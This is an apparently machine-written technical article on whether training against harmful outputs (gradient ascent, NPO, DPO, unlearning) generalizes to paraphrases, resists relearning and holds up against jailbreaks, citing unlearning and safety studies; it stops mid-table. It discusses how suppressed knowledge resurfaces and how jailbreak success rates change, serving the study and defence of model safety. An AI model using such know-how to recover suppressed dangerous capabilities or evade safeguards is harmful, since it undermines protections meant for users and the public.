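# Whether suppressing specific harmful outputs generalizes to paraphrases and survives fine-tuning

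## What would count as removing a behavior rather than a set of sentences?

Developers sometimes train a large language model on examples marked only as bad, so that it becomes less likely to produce them. They may want to stop it from insulting people, explaining how to build a weapon, or repeating a private person's details or the pages of a copyrighted book. The examples are a small sample of what the developers want to remove. The training may affect only those sentences, or it may also affect the behavior they exemplify, or even the knowledge the model needs to write them. Testing the model on the original examples alone cannot show which of these happened.

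### Probabilities and labels

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. For a response y of n tokens to a prompt x, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, write it in this form:

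P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every possible string gets some probability, however small, and together they add up to 1.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) from which the model computes its probabilities. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that, unlike in a database, nobody can locate a single training example in a model and delete it. All responses depend on the same parameters, so an update aimed at one response shifts others too.

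A demonstration is a prompt with a good response, and training on it makes that response more likely. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt with the better one marked, and training on it makes the better one more likely relative to the other. A negative label marks a response as bad without specifying what the model should write instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, give this missing target as one reason researchers understand such training less well than training on good examples. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so any probability the bad response loses must go to other responses. These could be a refusal, gibberish, or the same instructions in other words, and any of them would satisfy the label.

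### One wording among many

Suppose that a model, asked for something dangerous, gives a harmful answer with probability 0.40. Many wordings share that 0.40, and one of them has 0.02. Now delete that wording and nothing else, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again:

(0.40 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 0.38 / 0.98 ≈ 0.388

The harmful answer is only slightly less likely than before, and each of its remaining wordings has become about 2 percent more likely. To push the harmful answer below 1 percent, a developer would have to delete wordings that held 0.394 of the original 0.40 probability, or more than 98 percent of it.

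Real models spread probability in this way. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, can name the most populous nation in North America as "USA", "United States" or "United States of America". Holtzman and colleagues point out that a common form gets far more probability than a rare one such as "U.S. of A.". A set of instructions several paragraphs long has vastly more variants than the name of a country, too many for any list to cover.

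If training against the one wording lowers the probability of the harmful answer to 0.10, the drop from 0.388 to 0.10 is generalization, because the change to the shared parameters has lowered the probability of wordings that nobody marked. Generalization can also overshoot and make harmless answers about chemistry less likely.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression makes an output less likely, whether or not the model can still produce it. Removal also requires eliminating the influence of the training data behind that output. Bogen and colleagues argue that neither change guarantees the other. A model may keep a phone number in its parameters but almost never print it. A model that never saw the number may still print it because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

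*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a state between suppression and erasure, in which training has weakened the model's internal representation of the content but not erased it. The survey classifies most gradient-based methods, which include the usual ways of training on negative labels, as suppression, the lowest level on its scale.

Unlearning, strictly speaking, is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers now use the word for almost any attempt to make a model stop producing something, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue against this broad use in *Position*. They accept that if the goal is only to control outputs, a user who never receives the dangerous answer has no reason to care what the parameters hold. But controlling outputs is not enough once people can rephrase the request or train the model further, and anyone can do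 both if the model's parameters are public.

### Behaviors and pieces of content

Helping people make bombs is a behavior. A piece of content is narrower, such as the fact that the novelist Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction. She is one of 200 authors that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented for *TOFU*, with 20 questions and answers about each, so that no model could have already seen the facts in training. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

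Someone has to decide what a behavior includes. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bombs should withhold only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them, and the training data doesn't determine the answer. The scope of content can be unclear too. A model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France might still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital, and "forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or the films that others made. But for a single fact, a tester can at least write down the right answer and its paraphrases, which nobody can do for "dangerous advice".

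Knowledge and propensities may also have different origins in the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) conjecture that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, while propensities such as toxicity or a readiness to go along with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge. They propose this to explain some conflicting results described below, but it also bears on whether there is a standard for removal to meet.

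### The retrained reference

That standard is the retrained reference, a model trained again from the start without the data in question. Call the full training data D, the part to be forgotten F (the forget set), and the remainder R (the retain set). Training involves chance, so training on R can produce different models with different probabilities. Under the definition that Yoon and colleagues adopt, unlearning is exact when it produces the same models with the same probabilities as training on R. It is approximate when the difference stays below a chosen tolerance, which researchers can measure in the parameters or in the outputs.

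Such a reference is easy to make for Carmen Montenegro because the facts about her occur only in the fine-tuning data, so an experimenter can leave them out and fine-tune again. The resulting model is the standard for how little a model should know about her. Though trained without her name, it will still guess a genre when asked, and will sometimes guess correctly. A model that refuses every question about her, or gives the right answer a probability of nearly zero, therefore also differs from the reference.

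Matching the reference can also require more than suppressing outputs. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained its model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The company could make its model refuse those problems, but the model could still use the skill it had gained to solve new ones. A model trained without the solutions would lack that skill, so real removal would have to eliminate it.

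The reference is harder to build with real-world content. The same fact may appear in many documents, and Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, compare finding all of them to finding a needle in a haystack. If some copies stay in R, the reference itself will give the answer. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the retrained model as a direct reference for language models. Yoon and colleagues reply that a standard does not change because it is expensive to meet, and that researchers who cannot meet it should use a declared substitute or claim only suppression. That seems the better rule, because it reserves the word "removal" for claims that could be shown to be false.

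A reference can hardly be built for a behavior, because there is no definite F. A model's ability to explain how to synthesize a toxic molecule is a pattern learned from many texts, most of them about harmless chemistry. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by recombining the harmless knowledge it keeps. A developer's list of harmful answers gives examples of the behavior but doesn't identify the training data that made it possible.

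O'Brien and colleagues came closest to producing a retrained reference for a whole domain. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and military uses. Their stricter filter discarded 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models did poorly on a test of hazardous biology, and continued to do so through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the kind of text that had been filtered out. They could still use such information when the prompt supplied it, so lacking the knowledge had not made them refuse to help.

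Two other teams filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of training data and got a different result. After ordinary safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues then tested one team's models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning attacks. Evidently, keeping insults out of a model's training data doesn't ensure that it will decline to write them. To judge whether a behavior has been removed, a tester therefore has to compare the model's answers with a stated policy and measure how much the unwanted answers have decreased and how robust that decrease is.

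### Tests that go beyond the training examples

If a developer has penalized fifty written answers to questions about explosives, a tester can start by asking new questions of the same kind, whose harmful answers were not among the fifty. The tester can then reword the old questions, for example as a story or without technical terms, and then ask them in Hindi or Telugu. The tester can also train the model further on harmless text that contains nothing about explosives (benign fine-tuning) and see whether the old answers return (relearning). Lastly, the tester can check whether the information can still be read from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) combines most of these checks.

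Whether a wide effect is desirable depends on the target. A developer who penalizes fifty answers about explosives will be pleased if this also makes harmful answers about poisons less common. But if making a model forget Carmen Montenegro also makes it forget the other invented authors, the method has failed. In one run that Maini and colleagues describe in detail, accuracy fell sharply both on the authors to be forgotten and on those to be kept.

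Recovery tests are better at showing that a fact remains in a model than at showing that it is gone. If a reworded question elicits a specific fact that nobody could guess, the fact was still in the model, but an eleventh rewording may succeed after ten have failed. Where a reference model exists, recovery after benign fine-tuning should also be compared with the reference's results after the same training, since the reference might improve too. Only a gain beyond the reference's suggests that something from the forget set remained.

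### Benchmarks and measures

Maini and colleagues score forgetting with a truth ratio. For each question, they take the average probability that the model gives to five false answers and divide it by the probability of the true one, after adjusting for length. They paraphrase the true answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording it used. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained reference. The p-value is the "forget quality", and a high value means the test found no significant difference between the two models. When the task was to forget two authors, none of their four baseline methods reached even 0.05, although the comparison used only 40 questions.

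RWKU, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, tests how well a model has been made to forget 200 famous real people. Its 13,131 probes include fill-in-the-blank sentences, plain questions and adversarial prompts. It supplies no forget set and has no retrained reference model, so its scores measure how well suppression holds up.

A common test for behaviors is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 510 harmful requests in areas from cybercrime to harassment. A classifier judges whether each response does the harmful thing requested, so a harmful response counts however it is worded.

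The usual score on such requests is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that get a harmful answer. It differs from the 0.40 in the earlier example because Mazeika and colleagues let the model pick its most probable token at every step, so each prompt gets one fixed response, which counts as either harmful or harmless. A small shift in probabilities can therefore change how a prompt is counted, while a large shift can leave the rate unchanged. With the cruder scoring of earlier studies, changing how many tokens the model generated could also move the rate by up to 30 percent, which makes rates from different papers hard to compare.

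Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. High perplexity is a sign of suppression on a forget set, but a sign of damage on ordinary text. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) measured a perplexity of 7.90 on general web text for Zephyr, an open chat model. One method of making the model forget biology raised this to 2.13 billion, while another raised it to 10.3. A model with a perplexity in the billions on ordinary text will rarely give a usable recipe for anything, so a low attack success rate would not show whether the training had affected the targeted behavior specifically.

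## What does a negative label do to the model's probabilities?

A negative label has no effect on a model until a developer turns it into a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss (written ∇), which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. The label doesn't specify how strongly to lower the output's probability or when to stop. The common losses differ mainly on these points, and much less in how they affect unlabeled outputs.

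### The losses

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the probability under a frozen copy from before this training. (The frozen copy has seen the forget set, so it is not the retrained reference.) Training on a good example minimizes −log π(y | x). Gradient ascent removes the minus sign, so that the response becomes less likely:

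L = log π(y | x), with gradient ∇ log π(y | x)

The other losses multiply this same gradient by a weight that changes during training.

Unlikelihood training began as a cure for repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that when their model always picked its most probable token, 43 percent of the short word sequences it produced were repeats, against 0.5 percent in human text. They penalized tokens that had already appeared. For a token with probability p, the loss is

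L = −log(1 − p), with gradient [p / (1 − p)] ∇ log p

The weight p / (1 − p) is 9 for a token with probability 0.9 and about 0.001 for a token with probability 0.001, so the loss pushes a token down less as its probability falls. Welleck and colleagues combined this loss with ordinary training on the correct next token, which also gave their models a positive signal at every step.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same prompt. Let Δ be the margin between them, measured against the frozen copy:

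Δ = log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developer chooses. The rejected response's half of the gradient is βσ(−βΔ) ∇ log π(y⁻ | x), which is gradient ascent with a weight that shrinks as the margin Δ grows. The weight depends only on the margin, so it doesn't change if both responses become less likely at the same rate.

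Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, obtained NPO by deleting the preferred response from the DPO formula:

L = (2/β) log(1 + [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^β), with gradient W ∇ log π(y | x)

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start, π equals π_ref, so W is 1 and a step of NPO is the same as a step of gradient ascent. W then falls toward zero as the response becomes less likely. It falls more slowly with a smaller β, and as β approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

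*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for data in which each output is labelled only as desirable or undesirable. In the notation of *MR-Align* (2025), each example contributes λ − v(x, y), where v is the value of the output and λ is its upper limit. For an undesirable output, this equals λσ(β(r − z₀)), where r is log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, and z₀ is a baseline for how far the model has drifted from that copy overall. Writing s for σ(β(r − z₀)), the weight on the gradient is λβs(1 − s). This weight is largest when r equals z₀ and shrinks as r moves away in either direction, so the loss also does little to lower the probability of an output that has become far more likely than it was under the frozen copy.

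The table shows these weights for a one-token output whose probability starts at 0.1 and falls during training to 0.01 and then 0.001. The calculations use λ = 1 and z₀ = 0, and for DPO they assume that the probability of the preferred response doesn't change.

| Loss | Weight at 0.1 | Weight at 0.01 | Weight at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
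| NPO, β = 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| KTO, undesirable term, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.0098 |
| DPO, rejected half, β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |

A β of 0.1 is a common setting for NPO. Even with this setting, the weight drops to 0.02 after the log-probability of a whole response falls by 46 units, which is less than one unit per token in a 50-token answer. Whole-response log-probabilities can fall by tens of units, so this setting can have a stronger effect than the table suggests.

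### Why gradient ascent can wreck a model

The losses for unlikelihood training, NPO and KTO's undesirable term cannot go below zero, and they approach zero as the probability of the penalized output does. DPO's loss cannot go below zero either, but it constrains only the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so the log-probabilities of both can fall. Gradient ascent's loss has no lower bound. As the penalized output's probability π approaches zero, log π goes to minus infinity, so another step can always lower the loss further.

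A language model computes a score z for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

The slope of log p with respect to the penalized token's score is 1 − p, which is close to 1 once p is close to zero. Gradient ascent therefore keeps lowering the score by about η at every step, long after the output has become too unlikely to matter, and these unnecessary steps also change other responses.

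Zhang and colleagues worked this out for logistic regression, a much simpler model, with forget examples that overlap very little. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO it still grows, but only with the logarithm of that number.

The same difference appeared in Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. When gradient ascent was used to make the model forget two of the 200 authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell rapidly. The model's usefulness on other questions dropped to zero. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from case to case, and the researchers could find no pattern. With ten authors to forget, only variants of NPO got above the 0.05 threshold for forget quality.

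The damaged models produce gibberish. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a small Llama model, then asked it about the professions of an invented author's parents. It answered by repeating the word "always". The usual scores for forgetting were still perfect, because the model assigned the true answer a probability of practically zero.

GradDiff (gradient difference) adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set to gradient ascent. Li and colleagues note that the gradient-ascent term still tends to dominate. SimNPO, by Fan and colleagues, drops the frozen copy from NPO and uses the response's average log-probability per token.

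Zhang and colleagues also added a retain loss to NPO. To their surprise, a moderate amount of it improved forgetting as well as general usefulness. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes fluent sentences with the wrong details. A model retrained without the forgotten data would write similar sentences.

### One step on three candidates

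Suppose that a model is choosing among three candidates, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Apply one step of gradient ascent against C, with η = 1, directly to the three scores. C's score falls by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The slope of log p for C with respect to any other score is minus that candidate's probability, so A's score rises by 0.6 and B's by 0.3. Multiplying each probability by e raised to the change in its score gives 1.093, 0.405 and 0.041. These add up to 1.539, and dividing by that sum gives the new probabilities:

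A: 0.710, B: 0.263, C: 0.026

C has lost about three quarters of its probability, as intended. But B has fallen too, although nothing penalized it, and A has gained more than C lost. If C's loss had been shared out in proportion, as in the earlier example of deleting a wording, B would have risen to about 0.325.

For small steps, the log-probability of an unpenalized candidate changes by η times (its own probability + the penalized candidate's probability − S), where S is the sum of the squared probabilities, here 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. When C is penalized, the term in parentheses is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.46 = −0.06 for B and 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.46 = 0.24 for A, so B becomes less likely and A more likely. If A is penalized instead, the same step gives probabilities of 0.438 for A, 0.441 for B and 0.120 for C, so both B and C gain. Penalizing a likely output therefore frees probability for the others,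 whereas penalizing an unlikely one mostly moves probability from the other unlikely outputs to the most likely one.

Ren and Sutherland (2025) proved in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that, in a classifier with fixed features and a softmax output, a training step against one candidate always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other candidate. When one candidate already holds most of the probability, the probabilities of all the others fall. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is stronger the less likely the penalized candidate was before the step. Both conditions are common in language models, because only a few of the many thousands of tokens in their vocabulary make sense at any point.

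Changing the loss does not solve the problem, because for a single penalized token, the weight changes the length of the step but not its direction. In the example, unlikelihood training takes a step one ninth as long and ends at probabilities of 0.616, 0.298 and 0.087, so B still falls, but by less.

### The effect on another response

In a real model the scores come from the shared parameters, θ. A step of gradient ascent against response y to prompt x changes them by −η∇ log π(y | x). For a small step, the change in any quantity is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries. For some other response z to a prompt x′ this gives

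change in log π(z | x′) ≈ −η ⟨∇ log π(z | x′), ∇ log π(y | x)⟩

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product is positive and z falls along with y. z rises if they point in opposing directions and doesn't change if they are at right angles. With the other losses, the weight multiplies the right-hand side. In the example with three candidates, the inner product with C's gradient is 0.06 for B and −0.24 for A, so B fell and A rose.

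The formula is approximate but apparently accurate at the step sizes developers use. Wang and colleagues compared an inner product of this kind with the actual change after one update, at many points during training. The squared correlation was close to 1 for both DPO and a reinforcement learning method. Overlapping gradients are also one proposed explanation of relearning.

Two opposing effects determine whether penalizing an answer also makes its paraphrase less likely. Suppose the model is asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author from TOFU, writes in, and training penalizes the answer "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English". A paraphrase is "She mainly writes in English". The model is in the same state before the first word of either answer, so making "Hsiao" less likely there makes "She" more likely, if "She" was already a likely opening. Both answers end in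 "English", and making that word less likely at the end of the penalized answer also makes it less likely at the end of the paraphrase, provided that the model's internal states at the two points are similar.

If training changes only the model's last layer, we can write both effects exactly. The inner product is then a sum over every pair of positions, one from each answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the internal states at the two positions, multiplied by a number that depends on the tokens there. This number is positive when the tokens are the same, and usually negative when they differ and each is likely in the other's place. The similarity is nearly always positive. In one test on Llama-3-8B, *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that it was positive for over 99 percent of the pairs of responses compared. A paraphrase that shares the target's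 distinctive words in similar contexts will therefore tend to become less likely along with the target. A paraphrase that differs from the first word, and is already a likely alternative there, may become more likely.

### What happens to rewordings in practice

Ren and Sutherland measured this by using DPO to train several small models, of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs written in advance by people or other models. During training, they tracked the log-probability of many responses to 500 of the prompts. These responses were not in the training data and included ChatGPT's rewordings of the preferred and rejected responses, answers to other questions, and unrelated English sentences.

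The probability of the rejected response fell fastest. The probability of its rewordings fell more slowly, but faster than that of the preferred response's rewordings, so the negative signal reached wordings the model had never seen in training. However, the probability of almost everything else also fell, and after a while so did that of the preferred response. The lost probability went to whichever tokens the model already ranked first. Ren and Sutherland took the top-ranked token at each position along the preferred response and found that the log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Ordinary training on the preferred responses had raised their log-probability by less, from −130 to −90.

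So a fall in the probability of a paraphrase is weak evidence of generalization unless it is larger than the fall in unrelated text. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports that, in a 410-million-parameter model, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90, of rejected responses by 26.35, and of unrelated responses by 27.55. These numbers alone suggest that training lowered the probability of nearly everything, though less for the preferred responses, and did not single out the rejected ones.

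Ren and Sutherland proposed first training the model on both the rejected and the preferred responses, as if both were good. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely when DPO begins, so the squeezing should be weaker. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the standard model's 69 percent of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 percent of the time with Claude 3. But when Mouiche and Bahi tried this remedy, the preferred responses still fell by 12.20. They had more success with a factor that weakens the push against a rejected response once its average token probability drops below about 0.1. With this factor, the preferred responses rose by 1.17 and the unrelated ones fell by only 1.42, though the margin was smaller (8.48 instead of 14.45). NPO's weight works similarly, but it compares the response's probability with its starting value instead of a fixed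 threshold.

Li and colleagues found that training a model to forget an answer can make rewordings of it more probable. They took a Llama model of about one billion parameters that had learned the TOFU authors and trained it to forget 20 of them. Before the forgetting, they collected a range of possible answers to each question and grouped them by the probability the model gave them. A second language model judged the most probable group to be closest in meaning to the original answer. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of this group. Under gradient ascent the gain disappeared later as the model broke down, but under NPO it lasted.

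After NPO, the model's answer to a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa was that she mainly writes in English, although the probability of the original sentence had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06. English is an easy guess, so this answer proves little by itself. Stronger evidence comes from the whole forget set, where the answers after NPO were considerably closer in meaning to the originals than a retrained reference model's answers were.

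These results seem to conflict with Ren and Sutherland's because the two teams tracked different rewordings. Ren and Sutherland tracked ChatGPT's rewordings of someone else's answers, which were already improbable for the small models, like B in the example. Li and colleagues tracked the answers that the model itself rated most probable, like A. A negative label can therefore make a rewording more probable if the model already gave it a high probability, and users are most likely to see those rewordings.

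In one version of their method, Li and colleagues also penalize the model's own confident answers to the forget-set questions by sampling them and adding them to the forget set. This improved a score that combines forgetting with general usefulness, but left much of the gap to a retrained reference model. The small model's score rose from 0.58 under NPO to 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the reference. An eight-billion-parameter model that had to forget only two authors scored 0.49, compared with 0.44 under NPO and 0.62 for the reference.

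### When the probability goes to the opposite answer

Razin and colleagues studied a related failure of DPO that they call likelihood displacement, in which the preferred responses become less likely even as the loss falls. This is harmless if the probability moves to other good responses, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", but it may also move to far worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used one prompt at a time and single-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. When they trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the answers that gained included "Maybe", "No" and "Never". When the two answers were opposites, such as "Yes" preferred to "No", most of the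 probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer.

A model scores each token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with the model's internal state. A step of DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors have in common cancels out. For example, one coordinate might stand for agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −0.8 and "Never" at −1. If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference on this coordinate is +0.2, which points toward "Yes".

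A negative-only loss has no preferred token's vector to subtract from, so it moves the internal state directly away from the penalized token's vector. The logits of tokens with similar vectors tend to fall too. This helps suppression generalize to near-synonyms and works against the effect of the softmax, which raises their probabilities when the penalized token's probability falls.

In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. They had each model write two responses to every request and marked refusals as preferred. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a separate scoring model chose between them. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held back from training.

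This result shows that a negative signal can spread to a whole class of behavior, in this case the refusals that the researchers wanted to keep. It doesn't show that penalizing harmful answers produces more of them, because most of the penalized responses were refusals. Razin and colleagues prevented the spread by scoring each pair on the similarity of the internal states that its two responses produced, and keeping only the least similar 5 percent. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates more than adding an ordinary training term for the preferred responses did.

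### Whether one step predicts the whole of training

The squeezing effect and the overlap formula both describe a single training step. Wang and colleagues object to extending such results to a full training run, especially when the loss also contains a positive term. In their method, endpoint probing, they collect the finished model's answers to a set of prompts (the endpoints). They then go back to earlier points in training and use the same inner product of gradients as above to compute whether the next update would make those answers more or less likely. Because gradients add up, they can compute this separately for the positive and negative terms of a loss.

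They first applied it to NPO, training Llama models of one and three billion parameters to forget ten TOFU authors. The score was positive at the checkpoints throughout training. Although the labels only marked what was wrong, the updates kept moving the model toward the same final answers, as if it had a fixed target. This is partly a result of the method, since the probability of the final answers almost has to rise over the whole run, but it didn't have to rise so steadily. The target also may not be a good one. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that for NPO it often includes the old answer in new words.

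In DPO the negative term had a different effect. On new prompts from the same dataset as the training data, the positive term accounted for most of the model's movement toward its final answers, and the negative term did not clearly contribute. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive term moved the model toward its final answers early in training, while the negative term moved it away from them. Later in training, these effects reversed. Wang and colleagues saw this in both a Pythia and a Qwen model.

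When Wang and colleagues removed the negative term early in training, or the positive term late, other models judged the resulting answers worse. They took this as a sign that each term restrains the other when the other dominates training. If so, measurements of DPO are a poor guide to what its negative term would do alone, and findings about NPO may not apply to training that also includes examples of good answers.

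## Does penalizing some harmful responses suppress others that were never penalized?

A single training step can raise or lower the probability of a response that was never penalized, so researchers measure the effect of a whole training run directly. They penalize one set of harmful responses and record what happens to another set kept out of training.

### Five hundred malicious sentences

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, ran an early experiment of this kind on small dialogue models, which read a line of conversation and write a reply. They used three models, trained respectively on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, telephone conversations (Switchboard) and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). They wrote 500 malicious replies to train against, such as "you are stupid", and held back 500 similar ones, such as "you are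 so stupid".

The models rarely produced such a reply as their top output, so He and Glass measured how easily one could be provoked, using a program that searched for inputs that would make a malicious sentence likely. On Switchboard, a sentence counted as a hit if the program found an input that gave it a higher average log-probability per word than real replies in the test data. On the other two datasets, every word had to pass that threshold.

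During training, whenever the same program found a hit, He and Glass applied gradient ascent to the sentence until it no longer counted as a hit. They paired each of these steps with an ordinary training step on a real reply. They went through the list 20 times, searching for new inputs each time. They also repeated the experiment with longer lists, using a paraphrasing model to add one or four paraphrases of each of the 500 sentences.

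| Hit rate | Switchboard | Ubuntu | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized sentences, before training | 27.8% | 16.4% | 40.7% |
| Penalized sentences, after training | 3.8% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Held-out sentences, before training | 27.6% | 12.6% | 36.6% |
| Held-out sentences, after training | 13.4% | 2% | 12.2% |
| Held-out sentences, with 500 paraphrases added | 5% | 1.4% | 7% |
| Held-out sentences, with 2,000 paraphrases added | 2.6% | 0% | 6% |

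On Switchboard, training on the original list eliminated about 86 percent of the hits on penalized sentences but only about half of those on held-out ones. Adding the paraphrases closed most of that gap. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these results, because perplexity on ordinary Switchboard dialogue rose only from 42.8 to 43.5 even with the longest list.

The models may still have learned something narrow. In the examples that He and Glass print, the held-out sentences repeat the key words of the penalized ones, and penalizing one response should also make others less likely when they share its distinctive words and occur in similar contexts. The experiment doesn't show whether training against "you are stupid" would also suppress an insult with none of the same words.

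Training also suppressed harmless words. Many of the malicious sentences contain "you", "i" or "are", and these words sometimes became improbable even in ordinary dialogue. To fix this, He and Glass exempted six common words and the end-of-sentence marker from the negative update. With this change, only "hate" loses probability in "i hate you".

A similar problem arose when He and Glass penalized replies that models gave too often, such as "i don't know". Every penalized reply contained the end-of-sentence marker, so the marker became less likely and the models began to write long, ungrammatical replies. To counter this, He and Glass cut the update on the marker to a tenth of its usual size. A negative label doesn't identify which part of a response is objectionable, so training tends to suppress whatever the penalized examples share.

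### When the listed responses disappear before the behavior

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, argued for training large language models on negative examples. They argued that bad examples are easy to collect because users report them and testers can provoke them, whereas people often have to write good examples. They wanted the training to generalize, so that the model would also stop giving harmful answers to harmful prompts it had never seen. They accepted nonsense or an unrelated reply as a success, rather than requiring a good answer.

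One experiment applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using harmful questions and answers. After about 200 batches of examples, the loss on these answers had risen to about 60. If this loss is the usual average per token, the model gave a typical token in those answers a probability of around 10⁻²⁶. It still replied to harmful prompts with insults and other harmful text. After about 1,000 batches, it replied with only blank space.

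So the penalized answers had become practically impossible long before the model stopped behaving harmfully. Yao and colleagues found that the further training that ended the harmful behavior, about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent in, also left the model answering ordinary questions with nonsense too. A useful method has to suppress harmful answers that were never penalized without damaging the model's other answers.

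### The ripple effect

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but people can disguise the same request in countless ways. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Safe Unlearning* that penalizing the answers might work better, because the disguises all lead to similar answers. Their loss has three terms: an NPO penalty on harmful responses, ordinary training on refusals of the same requests, and ordinary training on good answers to harmless requests. The training prompts contain no jailbreaks.

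A 2025 revision of the study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and tested them on 100 others. It compared the study's method with refusal training, which uses only refusals and harmless answers, with DPO at two strengths, and with two methods that act on a model's internal states. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles these states on the text to be forgotten, and Circuit Breaker pushes the states behind harmful responses away from their original directions.

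Methods that acted on the harmful responses generally did better than refusal training. Attacks that put hand-written jailbreak prompts around the unseen requests succeeded 74.2 percent of the time against the undefended Mistral model, 27.3 percent after refusal training, and 1.7 percent after the NPO-based method. Zhang and colleagues call this spread of suppression to unseen requests the ripple effect.

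The original 2024 version used older models, 100 training requests from another collection and 20 jailbreak prompts. It gives attack success rates for trained and unseen requests side by side:

| Method | Vicuna, trained requests | Vicuna, unseen requests | Mistral, trained requests | Mistral, unseen requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 82.6% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| Refusal training | 57.0% | 68.6% | 28.9% | 38.5% |
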